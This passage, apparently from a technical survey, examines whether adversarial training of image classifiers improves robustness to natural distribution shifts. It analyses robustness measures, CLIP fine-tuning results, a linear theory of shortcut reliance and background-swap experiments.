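where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. If researchers turn a model f into a new model f′, for instance by adding adversarial training, the relative robustness of f′ is

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

In their example, model A's accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary pictures to 75% on shifted ones, and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. If we use the ImageNetV2 formula for β, standard models with the same ordinary accuracies would score 68.6% and 79.7% on the shifted pictures. Model A's effective robustness is then +6.4 points and model B's is −3.7.

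By this measure, A is far more robust, but B still labels more of the shifted pictures correctly. If A is an adversarially trained version of B, A's relative robustness is −1 point. B is the better choice for someone who only wants correct answers on the shifted pictures.

Relative robustness can also mislead. Suppose researchers replace a standard model of 80% accuracy with a larger standard model of 90% accuracy, and both lie on the curve. Relative robustness is then +11.1 points, which is a real benefit, but no more than the curve predicts from the gain in ordinary accuracy. Both models have zero effective robustness. A method that is worth using and helps specifically with the shift needs positive values on both measures.

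### The test on 204 models

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, including attacks, corruptions and seven natural shifts. The developers of 86 of the models had tried to make them robust through adversarial training, altered training images or changes to the network's design.

If reliance on non-robust features caused the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2, models with high effective robustness under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks should also have high effective robustness on the new photographs. The correlation between the two was −0.05, which is almost no linear relation. The correlation for corruptions was higher, at 0.24, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation between models.

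However, ordinary accuracy predicted the standard models' ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly, which left little variation to explain. Even among the accurate models that beat the trend, the largest effective robustness Taori and colleagues mention is 2.1 points. An advantage of half a point for adversarially trained models could easily have gone unnoticed in such data, although one of 13 points would have been obvious.

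The figures for attacks and corruptions are also averages over many conditions. Results on some single corruptions, such as changed brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on newly collected photographs better than the averages did. But models trained on brightened or blurred pictures had no substantial effective robustness on those photographs, so the correlation doesn't seem to be causal.

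Some researchers doubt that artificial changes are such poor predictors. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites work by Laugros and colleagues (2021), in which robustness to artificial changes correlated much more strongly with robustness to natural shifts when the artificial changes were more varied. The guide's own benchmark covers 40 pre-trained networks and 7,200 measurements of robustness, but it uses only artificial changes, so it cannot test this correlation.

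The result for ImageNetV2 is less surprising given how its makers collected it. The new photographs come from the same website and roughly the same years as the originals, so the cameras and the photographers' habits are probably similar. Otters still have fur and most cows still stand on grass, so both the faint patterns and the visible ones should mostly keep their relation to the label. A feature can still work on ImageNetV2 even if an attacker can reverse it very easily, just as the faint texture in the worked example still worked at the new source. Because ImageNetV2 stays close to the original source, accuracy on it is weak evidence of how a classifier will perform on images from a hospital with a different scanner.

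### Video frames and renditions

Adversarially trained models did stand out in two other kinds of test. In the first, Taori and colleagues used two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Ordinary accuracy is measured on one chosen frame of each video. For shifted accuracy, a model gets credit only if it also correctly labels the ten frames before and the ten after.

| Video collection | Average effective robustness | Average relative robustness (ResNet-50 models) |
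|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | +6.7 points | −8.5 points |
| YTBB-Robust | +4.9 points | −0.7 points |

Adversarially trained models changed their answers less often from one frame to the next than standard models of equal accuracy would have. But they also got more of the chosen frames wrong, so on average the adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were right in fewer videos than the standard ResNet-50.

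This test closely resembles an attack. Neighbouring frames differ by a slight movement or a little blur, and the scoring uses each model's worst frame, which is the one an attacker with only about twenty options might choose. However, even a slight movement can exceed the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budgets used in training. The benefit of adversarial training seems to extend somewhat beyond the changes the models trained on.

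The other exception is ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions. One adversarially trained model, which also removes noise from its internal features, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points. Its relative robustness was 5.7 points, so it was also more accurate on renditions than the model it was based on. The noise removal may explain part of these results. A model trained with AdvProp, which combines unaltered and adversarial pictures, had a smaller effective robustness of 7.5 points but labelled 57.8% of the renditions correctly, the most of any model without extra training data.

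Renditions should be hard for a model with many non-robust features, because the fine texture that helped on photographs is missing or misleading. A cartoon dog has no fur, and a painted one has brushstrokes where the fur would be, though both keep the dog's outline. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail, so it should help here. However, a combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that alter training pictures without any attack, also reached an effective robustness of 11.2 points, so resisting attacks is not the only way to get better results on renditions.

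In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data. They reached a more optimistic conclusion, that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with others. Two of the methods add adversarial noise to the training pictures, but the study concerns accuracy on shifted data and doesn't compare it with resistance to attack.

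### Fine-tuning large models

Developers now often fine-tune a large model that someone else has trained, which means they continue its training on a smaller dataset of their own. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) followed 231 models through this process, none of them adversarially trained. All started from a vision transformer trained on 14 million ImageNet pictures.

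On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 1/255 peaked at about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%. Li and colleagues suggest that the models first use what they learned earlier and later learn non-robust features of the new data, which raise ordinary accuracy but lower accuracy under attack.

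If those late features also caused the failures on new kinds of pictures, accuracy on such pictures should peak and fall in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned models on one style of picture, such as clip art, and tested them on other styles. Accuracy on the other styles rose and then levelled off, closely following ordinary accuracy, with only a slight decline at the end. This suggests that the two kinds of failure have different causes. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the attacks and the changes of style involved different datasets, and nobody measured both on the same fine-tuned model.

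*The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) reports both measurements. The study fine-tuned CLIP, which can label pictures by comparing them with class names, without training on ImageNet's labels. The fine-tuning used ImageNet and was done either normally or with one of several adversarial methods. TeCoA trains CLIP to match attacked pictures to the right class names. FARE trains it to process an attacked picture much as the original CLIP processes the unaltered one. GRACE, the paper's own method, leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. It also disturbs the parameters during training and keeps the model's internal features stable under attack.

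The attacks in the table have an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and the last four columns show accuracy without any attack. ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings.

| CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNet, attacked | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 63.4% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 41.4% | 68.8% | 32.7% |
| Normal fine-tuning | 74.9% | 0.0% | 63.8% | 43.3% | 60.9% | 22.5% |
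| TeCoA | 52.5% | 24.4% | 41.1% | 25.9% | 44.5% | 5.1% |
| FARE | 47.4% | 13.9% | 39.0% | 28.6% | 47.8% | 6.0% |
| GRACE | 74.2% | 25.4% | 62.6% | 42.1% | 58.5% | 20.0% |

The most useful comparison is between normal fine-tuning and GRACE, because their ordinary accuracies are less than one point apart. Normal fine-tuning never resists the attacks, while GRACE resists a quarter of them. But GRACE is 1 to 2.5 points worse on all four natural shifts, which include new photographs, drawings and other renditions.

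GRACE differs from normal fine-tuning in several ways, so Chopra and colleagues also added its parts one at a time. When they added the adversarial part to a version that trained only the additional parameters, ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from 72.8% to 72.5%, and average accuracy on shifted and unfamiliar datasets fell from 55.0% to 54.0%. The paper's adversarial score, which also counts accuracy on ImageNet-A and a similar collection, rose from 8.2% to 22.2%.

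TeCoA and FARE score much worse on every shift, but they have also lost a lot of ordinary accuracy. On ImageNetV2, both score higher than the formula predicts, TeCoA by 3 points and FARE by 6.6. This is not good evidence for adversarial training, because CLIP was already 6.4 points above the prediction before any fine-tuning. The formula also underestimates weak models. Recht and colleagues tested an older method without a neural network that was right on only 35.1% of the original pictures, and it scored about 5 points above the prediction on the new ones.

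The sharp drop on ImageNet-A needs similarly careful interpretation. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, because it contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. For more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. A fall in ImageNet accuracy can therefore appear as a much larger fall on ImageNet-A. Normal fine-tuning also lowered CLIP's accuracy by about 10 points on ImageNet-A and 8 on ImageNet-R, so part of the drop comes from further training on ImageNet, with or without attacks.

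### The role of pre-training data

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, suspected that adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet ties a model too closely to that dataset. They instead trained a CLIP model adversarially from the start on DataComp-1B, a huge and varied collection of captioned web pictures. The first of three training stages used about 5 billion samples. The table compares their model, ΔCLIP, with OpenAI's CLIP, that same CLIP fine-tuned with TeCoA, and OpenCLIP, a publicly available version trained non-adversarially on other web pictures.

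| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 75.5% | 69.8% | 59.6% | 87.8% | 70.8% |
| OpenAI CLIP with TeCoA | 74.9% | 64.1% | 54.2% | 74.4% | 19.8% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 91.3% | 46.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 72.8% | 65.4% | 59.6% | 84.9% | 46.5% |

The first three models are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, so differences in ordinary accuracy cannot explain the gaps in the other columns. The TeCoA model and ΔCLIP both resist attacks, with accuracies of 42.5% and 60.0% on ImageNet at an attack budget of 4/255. Yet on ImageNet-R, the TeCoA model is about 13 points worse than OpenAI's CLIP, while ΔCLIP is 3.5 points better. Resistance to attack alone therefore cannot predict a model's accuracy on ImageNet-R.

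Wang and colleagues credit the variety of the training data. This is plausible, but ΔCLIP is also a larger network than the other three, and its training included machine-written captions. The comparison has no model of the same size trained on the same data without attacks, so it is unclear whether adversarial training raised ΔCLIP's score on renditions, lowered it or had no effect. On ImageNet-A, OpenCLIP may be the fairer comparison, since Wang and colleagues note that training on OpenAI's private data seems to help on that test. ΔCLIP and OpenCLIP have nearly equal scores there.

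Training on varied data was the most promising remedy in the tests of Taori and colleagues, but the benefit was small and unreliable. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures had −0.2. Training on only part of ImageNet, with fewer pictures per class or fewer classes, lowered accuracy and left effective robustness unchanged. Increasing the number of pictures alone therefore doesn't seem to improve effective robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) similarly concludes from four large CLIP models with different training data that careful selection of the data matters more than its volume. However, the four models' error rates on ImageNet-R differed little, ranging from 6.3% to 9.5%.

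Effective robustness is a questionable measure for comparing models trained on different data. The curve β comes from models trained on ImageNet, and the ordinary ImageNet test is in-distribution for them but not for CLIP. A model trained on the whole web may look robust on drawings simply because ImageNet photographs are no more familiar to it than drawings are. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) corrects for this by using ordinary test sets from the models' different training sources. After the correction, CLIP models without fine-tuning had no higher effective robustness than standard classifiers. The method requires full knowledge of the training data, so nobody outside OpenAI can apply it to OpenAI's own CLIP.

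Pre-training on even very large datasets has made little difference on ImageNetV2. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) compares 55 pre-trained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained on ImageNet alone. The largest pre-trained model has a billion parameters and learned from 2 billion captioned pictures. Some of the pre-trained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but none had more than 1.8 points of it on ImageNetV2. If much of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 comes from pictures that are less clear, as Engstrom and colleagues found, we shouldn't expect more data or fewer non-robust features to remove it.

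## Why adversarial training can increase reliance on shortcuts

Adversarial training can make classifiers rely more on shortcuts, as Moayeri and colleagues show with a simple mathematical model. Some shortcuts are hard for an attacker to change, and adversarial training can give these more weight. If shortcuts caused adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training should make classifiers use them less.

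### The linear model

The model predicts a number Y instead of a class, which keeps the mathematics simple. Its input X is a list of features that follow a joint normal distribution with mean 0. Some are core features and the rest are shortcuts. The number to predict is

Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W,

where θ* is a list of true weights, ⟨X, θ*⟩ multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, and W is random noise. Only core features have non-zero true weights. The shortcuts are correlated with the core features, but they add no information about Y once the core features are known.

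A trained model predicts ⟨X, θ⟩ with its own weights θ. Standard training minimises the average squared error, and with enough data it arrives at θ*, which ignores the shortcuts. Adversarial training instead minimises

L(θ) = E[max over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε of (Y − ⟨X + δ, θ⟩)²],

where p is the attacker's norm. Moayeri and colleagues prove that this loss equals

L(θ) = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖q)²,

with c₁ = √(2/π), or about 0.80, and c₂ = 1 − c₁², or about 0.36. Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's prediction error without an attack. The last term, ‖θ‖q, is the dual of the attacker's norm, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. It measures the size of the weights in the same way as Goh's formula for robust usefulness.

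The proof has four steps.

1. A change δ moves the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩. Hölder's inequality limits this movement to ε‖θ‖q in either direction, and the attacker can always reach the limit.
2. The attacker moves the prediction away from Y. If the error was r = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ before the attack, its size afterwards is |r| + ε‖θ‖q.
3. Squaring this and taking the average gives E[r²] + 2ε‖θ‖q·E|r| + ε²‖θ‖q².
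4. The error r is a sum of normal variables, so it is itself normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Therefore E[r²] = σ² and E|r| = c₁σ. Substituting these and regrouping the terms gives the formula.

The loss under attack grows with the ordinary error σ and the size of the weights ‖θ‖q. The true weights θ* minimize σ, but another set of weights may have a smaller ‖θ‖q. Putting some weight on shortcuts can therefore lower the loss under attack, even though it slightly increases the ordinary error.

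This effect occurs only if the features are correlated. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derives the ℓ2 version of the formula for uncorrelated features. The best weights under attack are then the true weights scaled down by a common factor, so a feature with a true weight of zero stays at zero. *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2020) allows correlated features and proves that a large enough attack budget makes the best weights all zero, so the model's output no longer depends on its input.

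### One core feature and one shortcut

Suppose Y equals a single core feature that has standard deviation 1, with no label noise, and the shortcut is an exact copy of that feature. Any two weights that add up to 1 then predict Y perfectly, σ is 0, and the loss is just ε²‖θ‖q².

| Attacker's norm | Loss with the core feature alone | Loss with the weight split equally |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ε² | ε²/4 |
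| ℓ2 | ε² | ε²/2 |
| ℓ∞ | ε² | ε² |

If a model uses only the core feature, every attacker can move that feature, and therefore the prediction, by ε. Suppose the model instead splits its weight evenly between the core feature and a shortcut. An ℓ1 attacker must share its budget of ε across both features, so it can move the prediction by only ε/2. An ℓ2 attacker's best option is to move each feature by ε/√2, which moves the prediction by ε/√2. An ℓ∞ attacker can move both features by the full ε, so the prediction still moves by ε and splitting the weight doesn't help.

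Moayeri and colleagues describe adversarial training as a game between the model and an attacker. If the model relies only on core features, the attacker uses the whole perturbation budget on them and leaves the shortcuts untouched, which makes the shortcuts more reliable than before. If the model switched entirely to shortcuts, the attacker would leave the core features untouched instead. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the model therefore learns to use both.

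Under ℓ∞ attacks, the size of the features matters instead. Suppose the shortcut is three times as large as the core feature, so it equals 3Y. The model then needs a weight of only 1/3 to predict Y from it, and an attacker who moves the shortcut by ε moves the prediction by only ε/3. Using only the shortcut rather than only the core feature lowers the loss from ε² to ε²/9, and no combination of the two does better. If the shortcut is instead a third the size of the core feature, the best ℓ∞ model gives it zero weight.

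In photographs, the larger shortcut can be a large, visible background such as a pasture. A model that has to withstand small attacks benefits from relying on the pasture, even though it has nothing to do with what makes an animal a cow.

The difference between the norms also appears in linear regression. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) compares adversarial training with two common methods for keeping a model's weights small. Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights and tends to set many to exactly zero. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights and tends to share weight among correlated features. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, ℓ∞ training gave nearly the same weights as Lasso, and ℓ2 training behaved much like ridge regression. This fits the two-feature example,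 where ℓ2 training shares the weight and ℓ∞ training may drop a feature.

### When the shortcut is less than perfect

Real shortcuts do not copy the core feature exactly. Suppose the shortcut has the same size as the core feature but a correlation of 0.9 with it, and the attacker uses the ℓ2 norm. Splitting the weight equally between the two features now gives an ordinary squared error of 0.05, while using the core feature alone still gives zero.

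| Budget ε | Loss with the core feature alone | Loss with the weight split equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

With the small budget, the harm from the shortcut's inaccuracy far outweighs the benefit of the protection. The split becomes beneficial overall with the large budget, which lets the attacker move a feature by a whole standard deviation.

The model starts to use the shortcut at a somewhat smaller budget, because it can do better than an equal split. In this noise-free example, the best model uses only the core feature until the budget reaches c₁√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. This threshold is about 0.35 for a correlation of 0.9 and about 0.11 for 0.99, so the model starts to use a more reliable shortcut at a smaller budget. If the labels are noisy, there is no such threshold, and the model puts a little weight on the shortcut even at a tiny ℓ2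 budget.

Moayeri and colleagues calculated the best weights for a larger example with two core features, three shortcuts and a little label noise. They measured reliance on shortcuts as the shortcuts' share of the summed squared weights. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, this share rose with the attack budget. Under ℓ1 attacks with a large budget, it levelled off at the proportion of features that were shortcuts, which would be 60% here. This happened because the ℓ1 penalty depends only on the largest weight and so favours equal weights. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the model ignored the shortcuts when all features had similar sizes, but relied on them more as their size increased.

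### What happens when the correlation breaks

Suppose that, at a new source, the shortcut keeps its size but becomes independent of the core feature. In the exact-copy example, the average squared error of the model with the equal split then rises from 0 to 0.5. The ℓ∞ model that relies only on the larger shortcut has an error of 2, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts 0.

The table gives a fuller comparison for the example with a correlation of 0.9 and an ℓ2 budget of 1. Each adversarially trained model has the best possible weights for the features it can use, so it may also scale its weights down. The last two columns give the average squared error without an attack.

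| Training | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Loss under attack | Error, correlation intact | Error, correlation broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial, core feature only | 0.50 | – | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial, both features | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

On data from the training source, the adversarially trained model with both features is clearly better than the one without the shortcut, with or without an attack, but it is worse once the correlation breaks. The comparison also shows that adversarial training lowers accuracy even without the shortcut, because it shrinks the model's weights, and that access to the shortcut makes the model sensitive to the change of source as well.

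Moayeri and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their five features, adding random noise to the rule that links the shortcuts to the core features. Before they added the noise, the model with all five features sometimes had a lower error than the model limited to core features and sometimes a higher one. As the correlation weakened, the five-feature model was consistently more vulnerable. They also tested the prediction on real networks, mostly with benchmarks that change the background.

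### When adversarial training reduces reliance on shortcuts

In some of those networks, ℓ∞ training seemed to make the model rely less on shortcuts than standard training did. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain this. The standard model in their theory gives shortcuts no weight, so adversarial training can only leave reliance at zero or increase it.

Standard models do use shortcuts in practice, partly because core features can be noisy. *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation* (Wang and Wang, 2024) analyses such a case with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The core feature follows a normal distribution centred on μ₁ for one class and −μ₁ for the other. The shortcut is centred on μ₂ or −μ₂, and the sign of its centre matches the label in a share ζ of the training data. The earlier worked example fits this model, with shape as the core feature,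 background as the shortcut, μ₁ = μ₂ = 3 and ζ = 0.95.

A feature separates its two groups more easily when they are farther apart relative to their spread. Wang and Wang measure this with a separability m, which equals μ² for a single number with variance 1. They prove that the best linear classifier for the training data gives the shortcut some weight whenever ζ is above one half. If the core feature and the shortcut both have a separability of 5 and ζ is 0.999, this classifier correctly classifies only 82.7% of test data in which the shortcut agrees with the label half the time. A more separable core feature makes the classifier less dependent on the shortcut.

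In January 2026, Wang, Pan and Wang added attacks to this setting in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes every time the model does, so they used a simplified version with two stages. They fitted a classifier to unaltered data, perturbed the data once to attack that classifier, and fitted a second classifier to the perturbed data. They then compared the two classifiers on unperturbed test data in which the shortcut was uninformative.

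The effect depended on the norm, ζ and the separabilities of the core feature (m₁) and the shortcut (m₂). When the shortcut was more separable and the correlation was strong, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations could make the second classifier worse, in line with Moayeri and colleagues. But ℓ∞ perturbations could improve it when the correlation was only moderate, or when the correlation was strong but the core feature was more separable. In simulations, ℓ2 perturbations produced only scattered improvements, which Wang and colleagues attributed to noise.

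A version with least-squares classifiers, simple enough to work out by hand, shows why. The result depends on each feature's average signal, which is the average of the feature times the label. This is μ₁ for the core feature but only (2ζ − 1)μ₂ for the shortcut, because the shortcut points the wrong way in some training examples. An ℓ∞ attack subtracts ε from both signals, so it removes a larger share of the weaker one. If the shortcut has the weaker average signal, the second classifier relies on it less.

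An ℓ2 attack instead moves each feature in proportion to its weight. Because the shortcut is erratic, a least-squares classifier gives it a small weight relative to its average signal. The attack therefore removes a smaller share of the shortcut's signal than of the core feature's, so the second classifier relies more on the shortcut.

In the table, all features have a variance of 1 within each group. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.5 and the ℓ2 budget is 0.71, following the rule Wang and colleagues use to make the two budgets comparable. The last three columns give accuracy on unperturbed data where the shortcut is uninformative.

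| ζ | m₁ | m₂ | Average signals (core, shortcut) | No attack in training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4 | 9 | 2.0, 1.2 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 97.1% |
| 0.95 | 4 | 9 | 2.0, 2.7 | 83.7% | 81.4% | 76.1% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 4 | 3.0, 1.8 | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.1% |

In the top row, the shortcut is more separable than the core feature, but it is wrong so often that its average signal is weaker, and ℓ∞ training helps. The gains in the two cases where ℓ∞ training helps are tiny compared with the loss in the middle row, partly because the first classifier already did well in both. In these examples, ℓ∞ training increases reliance on the shortcut where that reliance was doing the most harm, and reduces it only where it was doing little.

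The two theories are compatible on ℓ∞ training, which in both favours features with a strong signal relative to the budget, whether they are core features or shortcuts. Moayeri and colleagues strengthen the shortcut by scaling it up, while Wang and colleagues can also weaken it by making it agree with the label less often.

The effect of adversarial training on shortcuts can also depend on the attack. In *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022) used one perturbation for all the training pictures from the same source, such as photographs taken on grass, instead of one for each picture. They argue that a shared perturbation mostly disrupts what the pictures have in common, which is often the background. They trained on ImageNet objects with backgrounds from the same class and tested on objects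 with random backgrounds. Accuracy was 72.6%, against 71.9% for standard training, a gain too small to confirm their argument.

### From linear models to real classifiers

Wang and colleagues' two-stage substitute for adversarial training omits the repeated cycle of attacking the model and refitting it. For a linear classifier under ℓ∞ attacks, this often makes no difference. The best attack depends only on the signs of the weights, so if refitting changes no sign, the next attack is the same and further rounds would not change the classifier. Wang and colleagues also ran ordinary adversarial training, with a new attack at every step, and saw the same pattern.

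The stand-in becomes less reliable when the budget exceeds a feature's average signal. Balcan and colleagues prove for one common type of linear classifier that the weight of such a feature cannot keep its sign between rounds. The attack reverses the feature, the refitted classifier reverses its weight, and the next attack reverses the feature again, so training may never settle. In the top row of the table, any ℓ∞ budget above 1.2 would exceed the shortcut's average signal. Balcan and colleagues also show that minimising the worst-case loss directly, as in Moayeri and colleagues' formula, avoids the cycle and gives such features no weight.

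Moayeri and colleagues' formula has a different limitation, because it describes the ideal result of training on unlimited data. Xing and colleagues prove that a slightly smoothed form of adversarial training approaches this ideal when the number of examples is much larger than the square of the number of features. They prove a similar result for a simple type of two-layer network. But when there are far more features than examples, ℓ2 adversarial training can produce a model that fits the training data perfectly, yet classifies new data under attack no better than a model that ignores its input.

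Both theories also assume that core features and shortcuts occupy separate parts of the input. This is reasonable for a cow and the grass behind it, but less so for an object's colour, which Moayeri and colleagues mention as a shortcut that may be entangled with core features. An attacker who changes the pixels of a red car alters both its shape and its colour, so a model cannot avoid the attack by relying more on one and less on the other.

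Feature strength may be the hardest quantity to carry over to photographs. In the theories, each feature has a known size or separability, but a neural network builds its own features from thousands of pixels, and nobody can look up how strong "grass" is compared with "cow". For this reason, Wang and colleagues tested their conditions only on synthetic data. Wang and Wang may have found a way around the problem by estimating separabilities indirectly. They measured a network's accuracy at two values of ζ, worked out which separabilities would produce those results, and used them to predict accuracy at other values. The predictions were close for several networks, including some trained on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. A similar estimate made before adversarial training could show whether the theory predicts more or less reliance on the background.

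## Tests that swap or break the background

If adversarial training increases reliance on shortcuts, adversarially trained networks should lose more accuracy than standard ones when the background no longer fits the object. In 2022, Moayeri and colleagues tested this on twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks from a public collection, ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s. For each size, five networks were trained against ℓ2 attacks, with perturbation limits from 0.25 to 5, and five against ℓ∞ attacks, with limits from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The baselines were a standard ResNet-18 and a standard ResNet-50.

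The baselines are more accurate on ordinary pictures. The standard ResNet-50 labels 75.8% of them correctly, compared with 56.1% (ℓ2) and 54.5% (ℓ∞) for the ResNet-50s with the largest budgets. A less accurate network may do worse on changed pictures for reasons unrelated to backgrounds, which complicates nearly every result.

### The same objects on new backgrounds

ImageNet-9, the cut-and-paste dataset of Xiao and colleagues, sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. One of its test sets pastes each object onto a background from another picture of the same class, and a second uses a background from a random class. Both sets contain the same kind of pasted edges, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, should mostly come from breaking the link between background and class.

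Moayeri and colleagues found that nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger gap than the standard network of the same size, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. The gaps mostly grew with the budget. The ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of the accuracy it had on same-class backgrounds, while the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

Dividing the drop by the starting accuracy may not be enough to correct for differences in skill. Recht and colleagues used a model of skill and difficulty for ImageNetV2. Under that model, if random backgrounds make the pictures harder by the same amount for two classifiers, and the first falls from 90% to 81%, a second that starts at 75% falls to 61%. The first has lost about 10% of its accuracy and the second about 19%, although nothing in the model makes the second more dependent on backgrounds. The starting accuracies are invented, but the example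 shows that lower skill alone could double the relative loss. As *Corner Cases* (2025) notes, Xiao and colleagues had also concluded that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds.

Comparing the two norms gives better evidence. Moayeri and colleagues note that each ℓ2 network has an ℓ∞ counterpart with roughly the same ordinary accuracy. In nine of the ten pairs, the ℓ∞ network is less accurate. If low accuracy caused the large gaps, the ℓ∞ networks should have had gaps at least as large, but fewer of them had gaps above the baseline. So ℓ2 training probably increases reliance on backgrounds more than ℓ∞ training does, as the theory predicts for shortcuts that aren't especially large.

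It is less clear whether ℓ∞ training increases that reliance. Half of the ℓ∞ networks had no larger gap than a more accurate standard network. In further tests on Wide ResNet-50, a network with more features per layer, ℓ2 training with a budget of 5 made the gap 50% larger, but some adversarially trained versions had smaller gaps than the standard one. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that less accurate networks may have smaller gaps because they have less accuracy to lose, but a real reduction in reliance under ℓ∞ training would fit the later theory of Wang and colleagues.

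The second background test used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures. Moayeri and colleagues kept each ImageNet network fixed and trained only a new final layer to tell landbirds from waterbirds. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than the standard network of their size.

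The new layer was trained on unattacked pictures, so its training did not reward resistance to attacks, and it could only use features that the network already had. If adversarial training had weakened the features that distinguish birds, the layer would rely more on the water or the land, because a linear classifier gives a shortcut more weight when the core feature separates the classes less well. This differs from the theory's explanation, in which the shortcut gains weight because it spreads the attack over more features.

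### Noise on the object or around it

Another way to measure reliance is to damage one part of a picture. If noise on the object lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points and noise on the background lowers it by 10, the network depends mostly on the object. Moayeri and colleagues used two datasets for this test. RIVAL10 outlines the objects in pictures from 20 ImageNet classes, merged into ten, and Salient ImageNet-1M marks the regions of core features throughout ImageNet, with soft edges. For each network, they compared the accuracy lost to noise inside and outside the marked region, and rescaled the difference to account for how robust the network is to noise in general.

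With ℓ2 training, sensitivity to the object fell relative to sensitivity to the background on both datasets, and it fell further as the budget grew. With ℓ∞ training, this relative sensitivity fell on RIVAL10 but not on Salient ImageNet-1M. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that shortcuts are weaker in Salient ImageNet-1M. When a network must choose among 1,000 classes, a smaller change to the background is enough to suggest a wrong one, whereas the ten classes of RIVAL10 have very different backgrounds. The conjecture fits the theory that ℓ∞ training favours only large shortcuts, but nobody measured their size. The tests also differ in that the networks needed a new final layer for RIVAL10 but not for Salient ImageNet-1M.

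Noise may bias this test, because adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to fine detail, which noise damages most. If a standard network recognises objects by fine detail and backgrounds by broad patterns, adversarial training would reduce the harm from noise more on the object than on the background. The measured sensitivity to the object would then fall even if the network used the object just as much. The rescaling corrects for overall noise tolerance, but not for a difference between the two regions.

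### Corrupted pictures and household photographs

Moayeri and colleagues also compared a shift that leaves backgrounds in place, ImageNet-C, with one that changes them, ObjectNet. The corruptions in ImageNet-C affect the object and its surroundings alike, so a cow still has grass behind it, but the grass is noisier. For ObjectNet, workers photographed objects in their own homes, where the background may not suit the object. The test used the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet.

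They divided each network's accuracy on the changed pictures by its ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet-C the ratio was roughly the same for all networks, but on ObjectNet it was lower for the adversarially trained ones. They concluded that adversarial training reduces accuracy on new data, beyond the loss on ordinary pictures, only when the new data break a shortcut. The ImageNet-C figures cover noise, blur and digital corruptions but not the weather group, which includes fog, so this pattern may not hold for every corruption.

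A falling ratio is weak evidence of broken shortcuts. On ImageNetV2, where most backgrounds still suit their objects, the formula for standard models predicts 63.9% for a network with 75.8% ordinary accuracy and 42.1% for one with 56.1%. The ratio drops from 84% to 75% only because the second network is less accurate. A fairer baseline for ObjectNet would be standard models with equally low accuracy, which is the baseline effective robustness uses. The collection contains one fairly good match, the ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 1, at 70.4% ordinary accuracy, and the standard ResNet-18, at 69.8%.

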